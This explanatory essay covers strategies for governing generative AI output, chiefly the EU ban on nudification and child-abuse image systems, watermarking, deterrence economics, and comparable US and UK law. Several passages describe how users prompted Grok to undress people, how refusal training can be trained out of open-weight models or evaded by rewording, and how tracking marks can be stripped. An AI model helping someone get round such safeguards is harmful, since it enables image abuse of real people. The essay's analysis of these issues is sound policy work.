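# Preventing harmful AI output or tracing it afterwards: two strategies for governing generative AI

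## Two ways to govern what generative AI produces

On 2 December 2026 two rules of the European Union's AI Act began to apply to generative AI, the kind of software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. One bans certain AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The other requires the output of systems that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 to carry a mark, meaning any machine-readable sign of AI origin. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban, and up to €15 million or 3% for failing to mark output.

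The two rules belong to different strategies. Prevention uses rules or technical safeguards to stop a system from generating harmful output. Accountability after the fact allows generation but imposes consequences on whoever causes harm with the output. Accountability depends on traceability, the ability to follow an output back to the system that made it or the person who asked for it. A mark on the output can help trace it but does not block it.

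Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, argued for prevention on the day the ban took effect. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, she said that removing fake nudes after the harm, or being transparent about them, "is not nearly enough". The argument against prevention is that safeguards also hinder people who mean no harm, while punishment can be limited to offenders. A ban also needs enforcing. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites for turning ordinary photographs into fake nudes were still reachable in the EU a day later. One day is too short to judge the law, but it does show that banning a tool doesn't by itself make it unavailable.

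### Models, providers and deployers

A generative model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developer sets them through training, in which a program goes through huge quantities of existing text or pictures and adjusts the numbers until the model can produce new material of the same kind. Most users type a request, called a prompt, into an app or website, and a company runs the model on its own computers and sends back the result.

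The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and offers it to others, from the deployer, who uses one other than for a personal, non-professional activity. An advertising agency that makes pictures with a commercial image generator is a deployer. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that added the ban, explains how it applies to each. Providers may not offer a system intended to produce the forbidden images, nor one that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to produce such images, not if it produces them by accident. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home for private reasons is not a deployer, so punishing him falls under other laws, mainly criminal law.

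Some providers publish their models' parameters. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the provider sees no prompts, keeps no records and cannot switch anything off. This makes both strategies harder to apply. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, the downloaded copy will also tend to refuse them, but a skilled user can train that tendency out. Filters and records on the provider's servers are not part of the download. EU lawmakers made some allowance for this by making a provider's duties on reported misuse depend partly on how it released the system, and they name open-source releases as an example. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) points out that open-source models may also include no watermark, the hidden statistical pattern that some companies put into their output.

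### The life of one output

One example of harmful output is a fake nude that somebody makes from an ordinary photograph of a woman he knows. Something similar happened in late 2025 and early 2026, when users of the social network X got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs with short text prompts. Many of those people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

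Developers can start preventing harmful images during training, long before anyone uploads a photograph. They can remove sexual pictures from the training data, which makes the model worse at drawing naked bodies, and they can train the model to refuse some requests. EU lawmakers list both as possible safeguards. Grok's developer is accused of doing the reverse by training on child abuse material.

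At release, the provider decides whether to run the model as a service or publish the weights. The EU ban applies mainly at this stage, because it forbids providers to put an unsafe system on the market. App stores and search engines also matter, because most people find these apps through them. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission sent questions to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. The provider also makes choices at release that affect whether users can be held accountable later: whether they must open an account, whether anyone checks who they are, and whether the company keeps a user log, its own record of which account requested which output.

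When a user uploads a photograph and types a request, a filter can reject the prompt. If the prompt gets through, another filter can inspect the finished picture before the user sees it, which is the last opportunity for prevention. Accountability measures are applied in the same few seconds. The server adds a line to the user log, and the software puts a mark in the picture or attaches one to the file, so that the picture can be traced later.

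Once he posts the picture, the provider has little control over it. The social network can check it for the mark and label it, or take it down. Either may reduce the damage, but the picture exists and he still has his copy, so neither is prevention in the sense defined above. With Grok, generating and posting were hardly separate steps, because the generator was part of the network.

When the woman finds out, she can complain to the network, the police or a regulator. An investigator then has to trace the picture to a system, the system to an account, and the account to a person. Any of these steps can fail. The picture may be a screenshot that lacks the information attached to the original file, the system may be an open-weight model on a private computer with no log, or the account may be in a false name. Her complaint can also help prevent similar misuse, though too late for her. Under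 the ban, providers are expected to correct misuse that people report, so their filters should be better at stopping the next request of the same kind.

### What colour copiers do about banknotes

Makers of colour copiers faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1990s and eventually used both strategies. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based mostly on government documents, begins with central banks that feared cheap colour copying would let the public forge money. Manufacturers feared that governments would shut down or cripple their industry because its products could be used for counterfeiting.

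The system for preventing banknote counterfeiting relies on a digital watermark that central banks hide in the note's artwork. Equipment or software that recognises the watermark stops the job. According to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, a dialog box then tells the user that the application does not support unauthorised processing of banknote designs and directs them to a website about the rules. Mitchell dates the system to 2004, but Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that Adobe had already built it into Photoshop the previous October and that many digital colour copiers also used it. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, the group of central banks behind the system, says manufacturers adopt it voluntarily.

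The tracing scheme is older. Since about 1993, many colour copiers and laser printers have added a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, worked out the code for one line of Xerox printers. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the dots give the date and time of printing and the machine's serial number. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains that this information is encoded in a grid of 15 by 8 positions.

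The dots help police trace a forged note after they have found it, but they do not stop anyone from printing anything. In the 1990s, police scanned the note with a program called BITMAP to identify the copier's manufacturer, which then helped them identify the particular copier. By 1998, about 23 countries were receiving the program.

Blocking copies of banknotes is easier than blocking harmful AI output. There are few banknote designs, central banks have embedded a signal in them that copiers can detect, and hardly anyone has a good reason to copy one. Nothing comparable exists for photographs of people. A filter cannot distinguish a picture of a woman who agreed to a nude image of herself from a picture of a woman who did not.

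Tracing needs no definition of what is forbidden, since printers put the dots on every page regardless of content. This is convenient, but it also makes the scheme easy to extend to other purposes. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that by 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros, though counterfeiting had been the only justification for the dots. Offenders can also interfere with the dots. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes how two computer scientists studied 1,286 prints from 141 printers and developed a tool for making printouts anonymous.

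### Tracing a machine and tracing a person

The yellow dots on a printed page identify the printer, but police need some record of who bought or used it to identify a person. Similarly, an investigator can learn from a mark on an AI image that a machine made it, and perhaps which company's machine, but needs a user log to connect the image to an account.

Records can sometimes do the job without any mark. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at a US government agency, printed a classified report and mailed it to a news outlet. FBI agent Garrick (2017), in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, set out how the agency found her. Creases in the copy that the outlet showed the agency suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. An internal audit found six people who had printed it, and only one of the six had been in email contact with the outlet.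 Garrick did not mention tracking dots. (He included only enough to justify an arrest, so it is possible that somebody read them as well.)

But the agency knew from the start whose records to search. A person who finds a fake nude of herself online usually doesn't know which service made it, because many could have. Tracing the image then requires both the mark, which can narrow the search to one provider, and that provider's log, which can narrow it to one account.

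Could the mark carry the user's identity itself? In principle yes, at a price. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, worked out how much text it takes to pick one user out of N, for watermarks that leave the statistics of the text unchanged. The answer is roughly

(log N + log(1/δ)) / h

tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word, δ is the tolerated chance of implicating any innocent user, and h measures how unpredictable each token is on average. The reasoning is fairly intuitive. Singling out one user among many takes a certain amount of information, more if false accusations must be rare, and each token has room for only so much of it. With a million users and δ at one in a thousand, the top of the fraction comes to about 20.7 (in natural logarithms). Varied prose with an h of 1 would then need some 21 tokens, and formulaic prose with an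 h of 0.1 about 207.

Those figures assume that nobody has edited the text; the equivalent result for edited text is an open problem. Detecting that a machine wrote something is a separate task that requires less text, and the amount needed does not rise with the number of users. For watermarks that slightly bias the choice of words, Li and colleagues prove that some texts are long enough for near-certain detection but too short for any method to identify the user reliably. The EU's marking duty requires only detection, so a provider can comply fully without helping the police identify the user.

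### Informing viewers and identifying offenders

Germani and Spitale distinguish watermarks from "AI-generated" labels by audience, though people often discuss the two as one thing. An invisible watermark is for software and forensic examiners, while a visible label is for whoever is looking at the content. A platform can use watermarks to decide which content to label, but it can also detect a watermark and not tell users.

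Who needs to notice a mark depends on the harm. If a fake recording of a politician works by fooling voters, a label that voters notice and believe removes much of its force, even if nobody finds out who made it. A label does far less for the woman in the fake nude, because the picture humiliates her even if her colleagues know it is artificial. Learning the offender's name might help her, and the public need not see any mark for that. Printer tracking dots are an extreme case of a mark hidden from the public, since for years hardly anyone outside governments and the industry knew they existed.

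Germani and Spitale stress that labels can also mislead readers. A watermark records where content came from, but readers tend to think the label tells them whether the content is true, even though plenty of AI-written text is accurate. Worse, once people get used to labels, they may start trusting anything without one, including the output of models that never added a watermark.

### Duties in advance and limits on output

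Preventing harmful output and tracing it afterwards both require a provider to act before anything goes wrong. Nobody can add a missing log entry or watermark to an image that is already in circulation, so the provider has to build in logging and watermarking beforehand, for every user. Marking does not restrict what anyone may generate, just as a printer that adds tracking dots still prints whatever its owner sends it.

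The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under that law assessed Grok as a risk. She asks whether Europe needed a new ban or just vigorous enforcement of its existing rules.

Like most laws, the ban is enforced after a breach, in this case through fines. It still counts as prevention, because a provider can break it by offering a system without adequate safeguards, before any victim has come forward. Under recital 12, providers remain free to develop systems that are technically capable of producing such images, so in practice a general-purpose image generator's compliance depends on whether its safeguards are good enough.

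## When punishment after harm can replace prevention

Societies allow many dangerous tools and punish the people who misuse them. Anyone can buy a kitchen knife or a camera, and the police step in only if the buyer uses it to stab or spy on somebody. Whether this could work for image generators depends on how often offenders would be caught and what a court could do to them. Economists have studied the choice between prevention and punishment since at least the 1980s, mostly for accidents and pollution.

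### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it, with safety regulation, which sets rules that apply before any harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), he named four factors that determine which works better.

The first is knowledge. People who create a risk often understand it better than officials do. This favours liability, which lets the people creating the risk choose the precautions. A user knows what he wants a picture for, and a provider knows its own model better than a regulator does. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI governance relies too heavily on prevention, because nobody can predict every harm that a system will cause once people use it. That is a good reason to have remedies for unexpected harms,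 but it has less force for fake nudes, which everyone can foresee.

Liability is also weaker when offenders cannot pay for all the harm they do, or when they might never be sued. Both problems are common with anonymous abuse online.

The last factor is administrative cost. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, illustrate it with two extremes. When somebody cuts down a tree in his garden, the threat of a lawsuit is cheaper than a system of permits. For air pollution, regulation is cheaper than having every injured person sue the polluters. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* similarly favours lawsuits for very rare events, since regulations are slow and expensive to write and enforce. Fake nudes used to be closer to the tree case, because making a convincing one took skill and time. They now look more like air pollution,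 since no court system could hear a separate case for each of the thousands of abusive images that Grok's users made.

Societies mostly left ordinary accidents to liability and regulated serious hazards to health and the environment. Shavell concluded that this division was broadly sensible because the four factors supported it.

### How weak liability changes behaviour

Shavell put two of the factors into a formula in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Somebody can spend an amount x on precautions, which lowers the probability p(x) that he causes harm of size h. Society does best if he minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

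x + p(x) · h

But his victims sue only with probability q, and he cannot pay more than his assets, y. What he actually minimises is

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and his assets. He therefore acts as if the harm were only q · min(h, y). If he could do $10,000 of damage, owns $2,000 and has a one in ten chance of facing a lawsuit, he takes as much care as he would over a possible loss of $200.

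Regulation's weakness in the model is that the regulator cannot see how dangerous each person is, so it sets one standard for everybody, suited to the average risk. People less dangerous than average then have to take more care than is worthwhile, and more dangerous people take too little. Shavell proved that regulation beats liability if q or y is low enough, or if people's risks are similar enough, and that liability is better otherwise.

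The model does not fit AI abuse perfectly. It assumes that nobody can carry on the activity without meeting the standard, but nudification sites can stay online despite a ban. It also deals with accidents, whereas a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague usually does so deliberately. Providers fit the model better because they want customers and can spend money on safeguards to reduce the harm those customers do.

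### Using both together

In Shavell's model, if liability is weakened but still has some effect, the best policy is to combine it with regulation. The regulator sets a minimum standard, and the threat of paying damages pushes the more dangerous parties to do more than the minimum. The minimum can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, which reduces the burden on harmless people. But if q or y is very low, adding liability gains nothing, and the regulator should set the standard as if liability did not exist.

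Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that offenders are too poor to pay or hard to catch. They model negligence, the rule that a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required, and assume that firms cannot predict how much care a court will require. Some firms may then take too little care, hoping that a court will not hold them liable, and others may take too much as a precaution. A safety standard can correct some of this, and again it should be lower than a standard used without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, found that the proof needed an additional, mild assumption.

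The 1987 version gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody knows what a court would count as careful. Generative AI is in much the same position, because few past cases show a provider how good its filter must be to avoid paying damages. A written standard would therefore help the provider even if every victim could sue.

For AI, this suggests that regulators can be lenient about safeguards where abusers face a real threat of punishment. They should rely on policing to justify a looser filter requirement only if the police actually catch abusers.

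### What each strategy has to assume

The case for allowing generation and punishing abuse rests on five premises:

1. The system marks its output or logs the request.
2. The mark survives until somebody examines the output.
3. The mark or the log leads to a person.
4. A court or another authority can reach that person and impose a sanction.
5. The sanction deters enough abuse, or repairs enough of the harm.

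In *Deep Fakes* (2019), published before today's image generators existed, law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described the difficulty of reaching offenders. They warned that the information attached to a file may not be enough to show who made it, and that a careful distributor can hide his internet address with software such as Tor. An offender whose name is known may live abroad, beyond the effective reach of American courts. Lawsuits are also expensive, which makes them unattractive against somebody with no money. If a woman sues under her own name, the publicity may lead more people to look for the picture.

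Chesney and Citron did not think these obstacles would always defeat a claim. They discussed which claims a victim could bring when she does know the culprit, including defamation and, if she took the original photograph herself, copyright. These claims matter because plenty of abuse happens among people who know each other. If a schoolboy shows a fake nude to his friends, one of them may identify him without the help of a watermark.

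The case for prevention has three premises:

1. A system can recognise harmful output when it is making it.
2. The people who would abuse AI use systems that refuse.
3. Safeguards block little lawful use.

How much abuse a safeguard prevents depends on how much it catches and how many blocked abusers switch to another tool. Its burden on everyone else depends on how often it refuses lawful requests. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its filter catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It blocks 900 abusive requests and 9,990 lawful ones, or about eleven lawful requests for every abusive one. If a third of the 900 blocked abusers switch to a tool without a filter, the safeguard has prevented 600 abuses.

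A filter that wrongly refuses some requests may still be worth using. An illustrator whose request is wrongly refused can often reword it, while the subject of a fake nude may suffer for years. But the filter would not be worth using if it blocked news reporting or medical material to stop something fairly minor. The judgment depends on how much each kind of error matters, as well as how many errors there are.

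### A worked example of deterrence

The premises for accountability can also be turned into a calculation, again with assumed numbers. Suppose that systems mark or log 80% of abusive output, that half of those marks or records remain usable, that 30% of the usable ones lead to a person, and that the authorities reach and sanction 20% of the people identified. The chance that an abuse ends in a sanction is

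0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024

or 2.4%. None of the four steps looks hopeless, but together they let off more than 97 offenders in every 100.

Now suppose the abuse is worth $100 to the offender, either in money he gains or in what he would pay for the satisfaction. If he weighs the odds rationally, a penalty deters him only when 2.4% of it is more than $100, so it has to be above about $4,170. If he can pay only $2,000, his expected loss is $48, and he goes ahead. Raising the official fine to $50,000 makes no difference, because he still has only $2,000.

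If every watermark survived, the chance of a sanction would double to 4.8%, and the necessary penalty would fall to about $2,080, which is still more than the offender can pay. His expected loss would be $96, so the abuse would remain just worthwhile for him.

The $4 difference matters little, because a slightly richer offender would be deterred. The calculation is more useful for showing where improvement is possible. Making every watermark survive would only double the overall chance of a sanction, because half survive already. Identifying people in 90% of cases instead of 30% would triple it, and sanctioning 80% of them instead of 20% would quadruple it. Either change would deter the man with $2,000. On these assumptions, a government that wants accountability to work should put more effort into investigation and international cooperation than into tougher watermarks.

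Repeat offenders are more likely to get caught. Someone who commits 50 such abuses has about a 70% chance of at least one sanction, if the cases are independent. A sanction may stop him and so protect later victims. But he will have gained $5,000 from the 50 abuses and can lose no more than $2,000.

The results are even worse for compensation. A victim who suffers $10,000 of harm would recover $48 on average. Even if every offender were caught, she would get only $2,000.

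The threat of prison or a criminal record can deter an offender who has no money, because neither penalty depends on his savings. If he dreads a conviction as much as losing $10,000, then a 2.4% chance of one is equivalent to a loss of $240, which is enough to deter him. An offender's inability to pay is therefore mainly a problem for fines and damages. But the authorities still have to find him, and criminal law is little use against somebody in a country that will not cooperate.

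Many abusers probably don't consider how likely they are to be punished. In *Deepfake Liability* (2026), Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky argue that most people who make sexual deepfakes do so casually, and that small obstacles, which they call friction, would deter the vast majority. If they are right, a refusal will deter more people than a distant and unlikely penalty, even though determined users can get round the refusal.

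### Free speech and harm that cannot be undone

A prior restraint is a government rule that stops expression before publication. American courts accept prior restraints much less readily than punishment afterwards. After publication, a judge can look at the work, hear why somebody made it and ask whom it hurt. A filter has to decide in seconds with almost none of that information. The person it wrongly refuses may have nobody to appeal to, and the public never finds out what that person would have made. This objection applies to filters that the law requires. A company that chooses to filter its own product may frustrate its users just as much, but it is not a government restraining speech.

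Chesney and Citron opposed a general ban on deepfakes partly for such reasons. A ban would catch harmless editing and discourage experiments in art and education, and officials could use it against people who parody them. Limiting the ban to deliberately deceptive fakes that do serious harm would not remove the danger of abuse, since prosecutors would still have to judge the maker's intent and might judge their opponents more harshly. A general ban would probably also fail in court. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court decided that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Chesney and Citron thought the decision left considerable room for narrow laws against harms such as fraud or the defamation of private people.

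But their argument also counts against broad punishment after the fact, because a satirist who fears prosecution may keep quiet even though no filter has stopped him. The argument best supports narrow rules, whether they apply before or after publication. A ban on sexual images of real people who have not consented is much narrower than a ban on deepfakes, and it threatens far less political debate.

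The usual reply to the free-speech argument is that some harms cannot be undone. Chesney and Citron themselves drew attention to short periods in which people make irreversible decisions. In 2016, just before American football teams chose their new players, somebody released a video of the player Laremy Tunsill smoking marijuana, and he may have lost as much as $16 million. That video was genuine, but a fake could have done the same damage. Elections have similar deadlines. During Slovakia's 2023 campaign, a fake recording spread in which one of the leading candidates seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Ball (2024) recounts in *The Deepfake Challenge* that journalists debunked the recording at once but could not publicise their findings, because Slovak law forbids media coverage of politics in the last 48 hours before a vote. The candidate lost, though nobody knows whether the recording was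 the reason.

The permanence of a harm does not alone prove that prevention is necessary. Murder is permanent, and the law deals with it mostly through punishment. If the threat of punishment worked well enough, few people would commit the act, and it would matter less that the damage was irreparable. The argument for prevention is strongest when harm is permanent and offenders usually escape punishment, because then the law can neither repair the damage nor deter others.

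### Punishing distributors or changing the technology

In *The Deepfake Challenge*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Dean Ball argues that American states should punish people who can be shown to have distributed deepfakes with malicious intent, but not toolmakers or people who merely make a deepfake. (The centre says that such studies do not represent its official position.) Large platforms would have to take down malicious fakes within perhaps ten business days of a victim's request. Ball thinks such laws are easier to enforce, because they respond to harm proved in court, and less likely to demand something technically impossible.

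Ball criticises a Tennessee law that lets people sue the supplier of a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing somebody's likeness without permission. Many general-purpose generators can do that, and he doubts that anyone can say what their primary purpose is. His objection is much weaker for a website that advertises undressing women, because the advertising makes its purpose clear.

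Ball's proposal also depends heavily on finding the distributor. He argues that watermarks and attached records are too easy to remove for the law to require them everywhere, so prosecutors would often need other evidence, such as the account that first posted the image. His approach avoids most of the burden on lawful users when prosecutors have that evidence, but without it the victim gets only a takedown, possibly two weeks after people she knows have seen the image.

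Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, takes the opposite view. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, by Heinz and Batista Cabanas, quotes him as saying of the EU ban that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here". He said lawmakers were therefore targeting the technology itself. The article describes this as shifting the main burden from individual users to the companies that build the models.

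Taken literally, Lagodinsky's remark is too strong. A 2024 EU directive makes several kinds of online violence against women a crime, so the EU has not given up on policing behaviour. But he is right that a few hundred companies are easier to supervise than millions of users, at least when the companies can be found.

Ball and Lagodinsky are partly discussing different things. Ball's study covers all kinds of deceptive content, including political speech, where a filter would block much lawful speech. Lagodinsky was defending a ban on one kind of image that has very few legitimate uses. A reader could consistently agree with Ball about election satire and with Lagodinsky about nudification apps.

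### Making providers pay

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose that victims sue the provider. They consider lawsuits against users close to useless, because users are hard to identify and typically have little money. American law also largely protects social networks from liability for what their users post. They cite Chesney and Citron as having shown that neither suing users nor suing social networks works, but Chesney and Citron made a weaker claim about suing users.

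Large AI companies, by contrast, have known addresses and plenty of money, so both q and y in Shavell's formula are much higher for them. They can also change the product. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would apply existing law on defective products, treating a generator without basic safeguards as badly designed. They want output to be traceable to its creator and systems to refuse to make sexual images from a picture of an identifiable person. Lawsuits would come after the harm, but their main purpose would be prevention, by making companies install safeguards beforehand. Courts and juries would set the standard case by case.

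Such a lawsuit would be hard to win. The provider can argue that someone else made the picture, and American product law usually compensates emotional harm only when it results from a physical injury. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare the provider to a person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable even though a child pulls the trigger. They also suggest that a victim could claim the provider's profits from the unsafe product instead of proving her own losses. They are less hopeful about political deepfakes, which damage democracy and may leave no individual entitled to sue.

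Some providers also have too little money to cover the harm they might cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to companies that sell AI legal advice. Many are young firms whose possible liabilities far exceed their assets, and they often use their terms of service to limit what they owe. Those terms bind only customers, so they would not stop a claim by a stranger whose photograph a customer had uploaded. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites research showing that a company can also arrange its finances to keep assets out of its creditors' reach, which the operator of a nudification site has good reason to do.

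Compulsory insurance is one remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which deals with the most advanced AI systems, explains that insurers base premiums on risk, so a company with few assets has to pay for expected harm in advance. If better safeguards lower the premium, the company has a reason to install them. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm that could never pay its victims gains nothing by insuring itself against their claims. This could work for a start-up that wants to operate legally, but a site that already ignores the EU ban would presumably ignore an insurance requirement too.

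## Rules and safeguards that stop harmful output from being made

The EU ban adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the Act forbids outright. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording. Point (ba) covers AI systems that, without an identifiable person's consent, generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of that person's intimate parts or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

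Point (ba) requires an identifiable person, so it does not cover a realistic nude of a woman who does not exist. Point (bb) has no such requirement and applies even to fictional children, as Alexandersson (2026) notes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*. Consent makes no difference under point (bb). Its only exception is for people with a lawful reason under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime. Providers need that exception too, because testing whether a filter stops child abuse material can mean producing some.

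### When a provider breaks the ban

A provider may not put a system on the EU market if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. This rule covers the typical nudification app.

For other systems, such as a general-purpose image generator, paragraph 1a of Article 5 sets a longer test. The provider breaks the ban only if all of these are true:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable.
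2. The output is reproducible, so one freak result is not enough.
3. Users can get it without significant technical modification of the system.
4. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

A generator with no safeguards at all is therefore legal if it cannot draw a convincing body.

Most disputes will probably be about the word "adequate". Under recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider with the best filter in the industry could still fail this test if nude images regularly got through. The standard also rises whenever competitors improve their filters. The test covers foreseeable ways of getting around a safeguard, so a provider cannot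 blame its users for a workaround that has been shared on forums for months.

Neither the article nor the recital specifies an acceptable failure rate. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital allows safeguards that sufficiently reduce its likelihood, which sounds easier to achieve. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before they can read the final version. Kolstad and colleagues' warning about unpredictable legal standards also applies here.

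### Consent and the limits of the ban

Consent must be freely given, informed, unambiguous, explicit and specific to the particular generation or manipulation. A woman who posts a beach photograph has not consented to a stranger using software to make a nude image of her, and a model who sells nude photographs of herself has not consented to the use of software to make new ones.

An app for adults who want nude pictures of themselves can stay legal. Under recital 12, its provider should distribute it in a way that makes it possible to reliably collect and prove the depicted person's consent. A consent checkbox would hardly be enough, since the person uploading the photograph may not be the person in it. The provider could compare the photograph with a live picture of the user's face, although that means collecting more sensitive data.

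Providers of general-purpose generators will probably find it simpler to refuse every realistic nude of a recognisable person, because their filters cannot determine who has consented. The ban does not require them to go this far, and some consenting adults will lose access to images that the law allows.

The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. A tool that realistically puts a colleague in swimwear can therefore be outside the ban, even if she finds the result humiliating. Medical imaging and virtual fitting rooms are also outside it if they expose no intimate parts or the person consents, and doctors do not need consent in an emergency. People may also use AI to brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background, as long as the edit doesn't expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

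These exclusions partly address the free-speech objection. EU lawmakers acknowledged in the recitals that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but considered it justified because they had tailored it closely. This tailoring also means that the ban misses some images that hurt people as much as the banned ones do.

### Users, fines and supervisors

Deployers are liable only if they make forbidden material on purpose. An advertising agency may therefore use a generator with poor safeguards to make car pictures, but it would break the ban if it bypassed the safeguards of a well-protected generator to make a nude image of a real person who had not agreed. Paragraph 1a refers to deployers, a term that excludes private use, although Alexandersson writes that the ban binds private individuals too.

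Jarovsky gives the maximum fine for large companies, which is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to leave the market would threaten it more.

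Which authority supervises a system depends on the company behind it. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission is also responsible for generators that are part of a very large platform or search engine, as Grok is part of X. National authorities deal with most of the rest, including most small nudification sites. In Germany this is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). Some other countries may not have an authority in place yet. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework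 for enforcing the ban. Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law.

EU criminal law may soon cover some of the same tools. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international association of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, describes a provisional agreement of June 2026 to update the EU's criminal law on child sexual abuse. The new rules address AI systems designed or adapted to produce such material. EU institutions must still formally adopt the rules, and member states must then write them into national law.

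### British and American rules

British law has focused more on the person who makes the image. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Unlike the EU ban, these offences apply to people who make images only for private use. In December 2025, the British government announced that it would also criminalise creating or supplying nudification tools.

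Britain and the United States also require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, *Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). EU law sets no fixed deadline.

Minnesota passed the first American ban on nudification tools themselves. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), it forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. This seems stricter than the EU ban, under which a provider can defend itself by showing that its safeguards were adequate. The penalty also differs from the EU's. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* puts it at $500,000 per violation, so a hundred images could cost a company $50 million if each image counted separately.

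The law took effect on 1 August 2026. Grok's developer, xAI, had sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban singles out speech for its content and forbids too much lawful expression along with the abuse. On 4 September a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues.

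The company says its image tool already has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. It has also begun suing users who it alleges got round those protections. So although it is fighting a preventive law in court, the company uses both strategies itself, filtering output and suing some users afterwards.

### From training data to user accounts

EU lawmakers list many possible safeguards in recital 12 and let providers choose among them. These safeguards work at different stages and have different weaknesses.

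Developers can begin by filtering the training data. A program scores each picture for how likely it is to be sexual, and the developer discards everything above a chosen threshold. To prevent fake nudes, the developer has to remove nudity in general. Removing pictures of the victim would not help, because the user uploads a photograph of her and the model can learn what naked bodies look like from pictures of other people. A filter that is too strict can also make the model worse at producing harmless pictures. When Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for its image model Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, the filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users found it harder to get good pictures of people from the model, and the company loosened the filter in the next version a few weeks later.

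In refusal training, which comes later, trainers give the model many examples of requests paired with the response they want, and adjust its parameters until it declines requests like the forbidden ones. The model acquires a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, so unusual wording or a fictional setting may get a different response. Refusal training is also a poor fit for image models, many of which can only turn a description into a picture and cannot decline a request. In a chatbot, the language model that passes the description to the image model can refuse instead.

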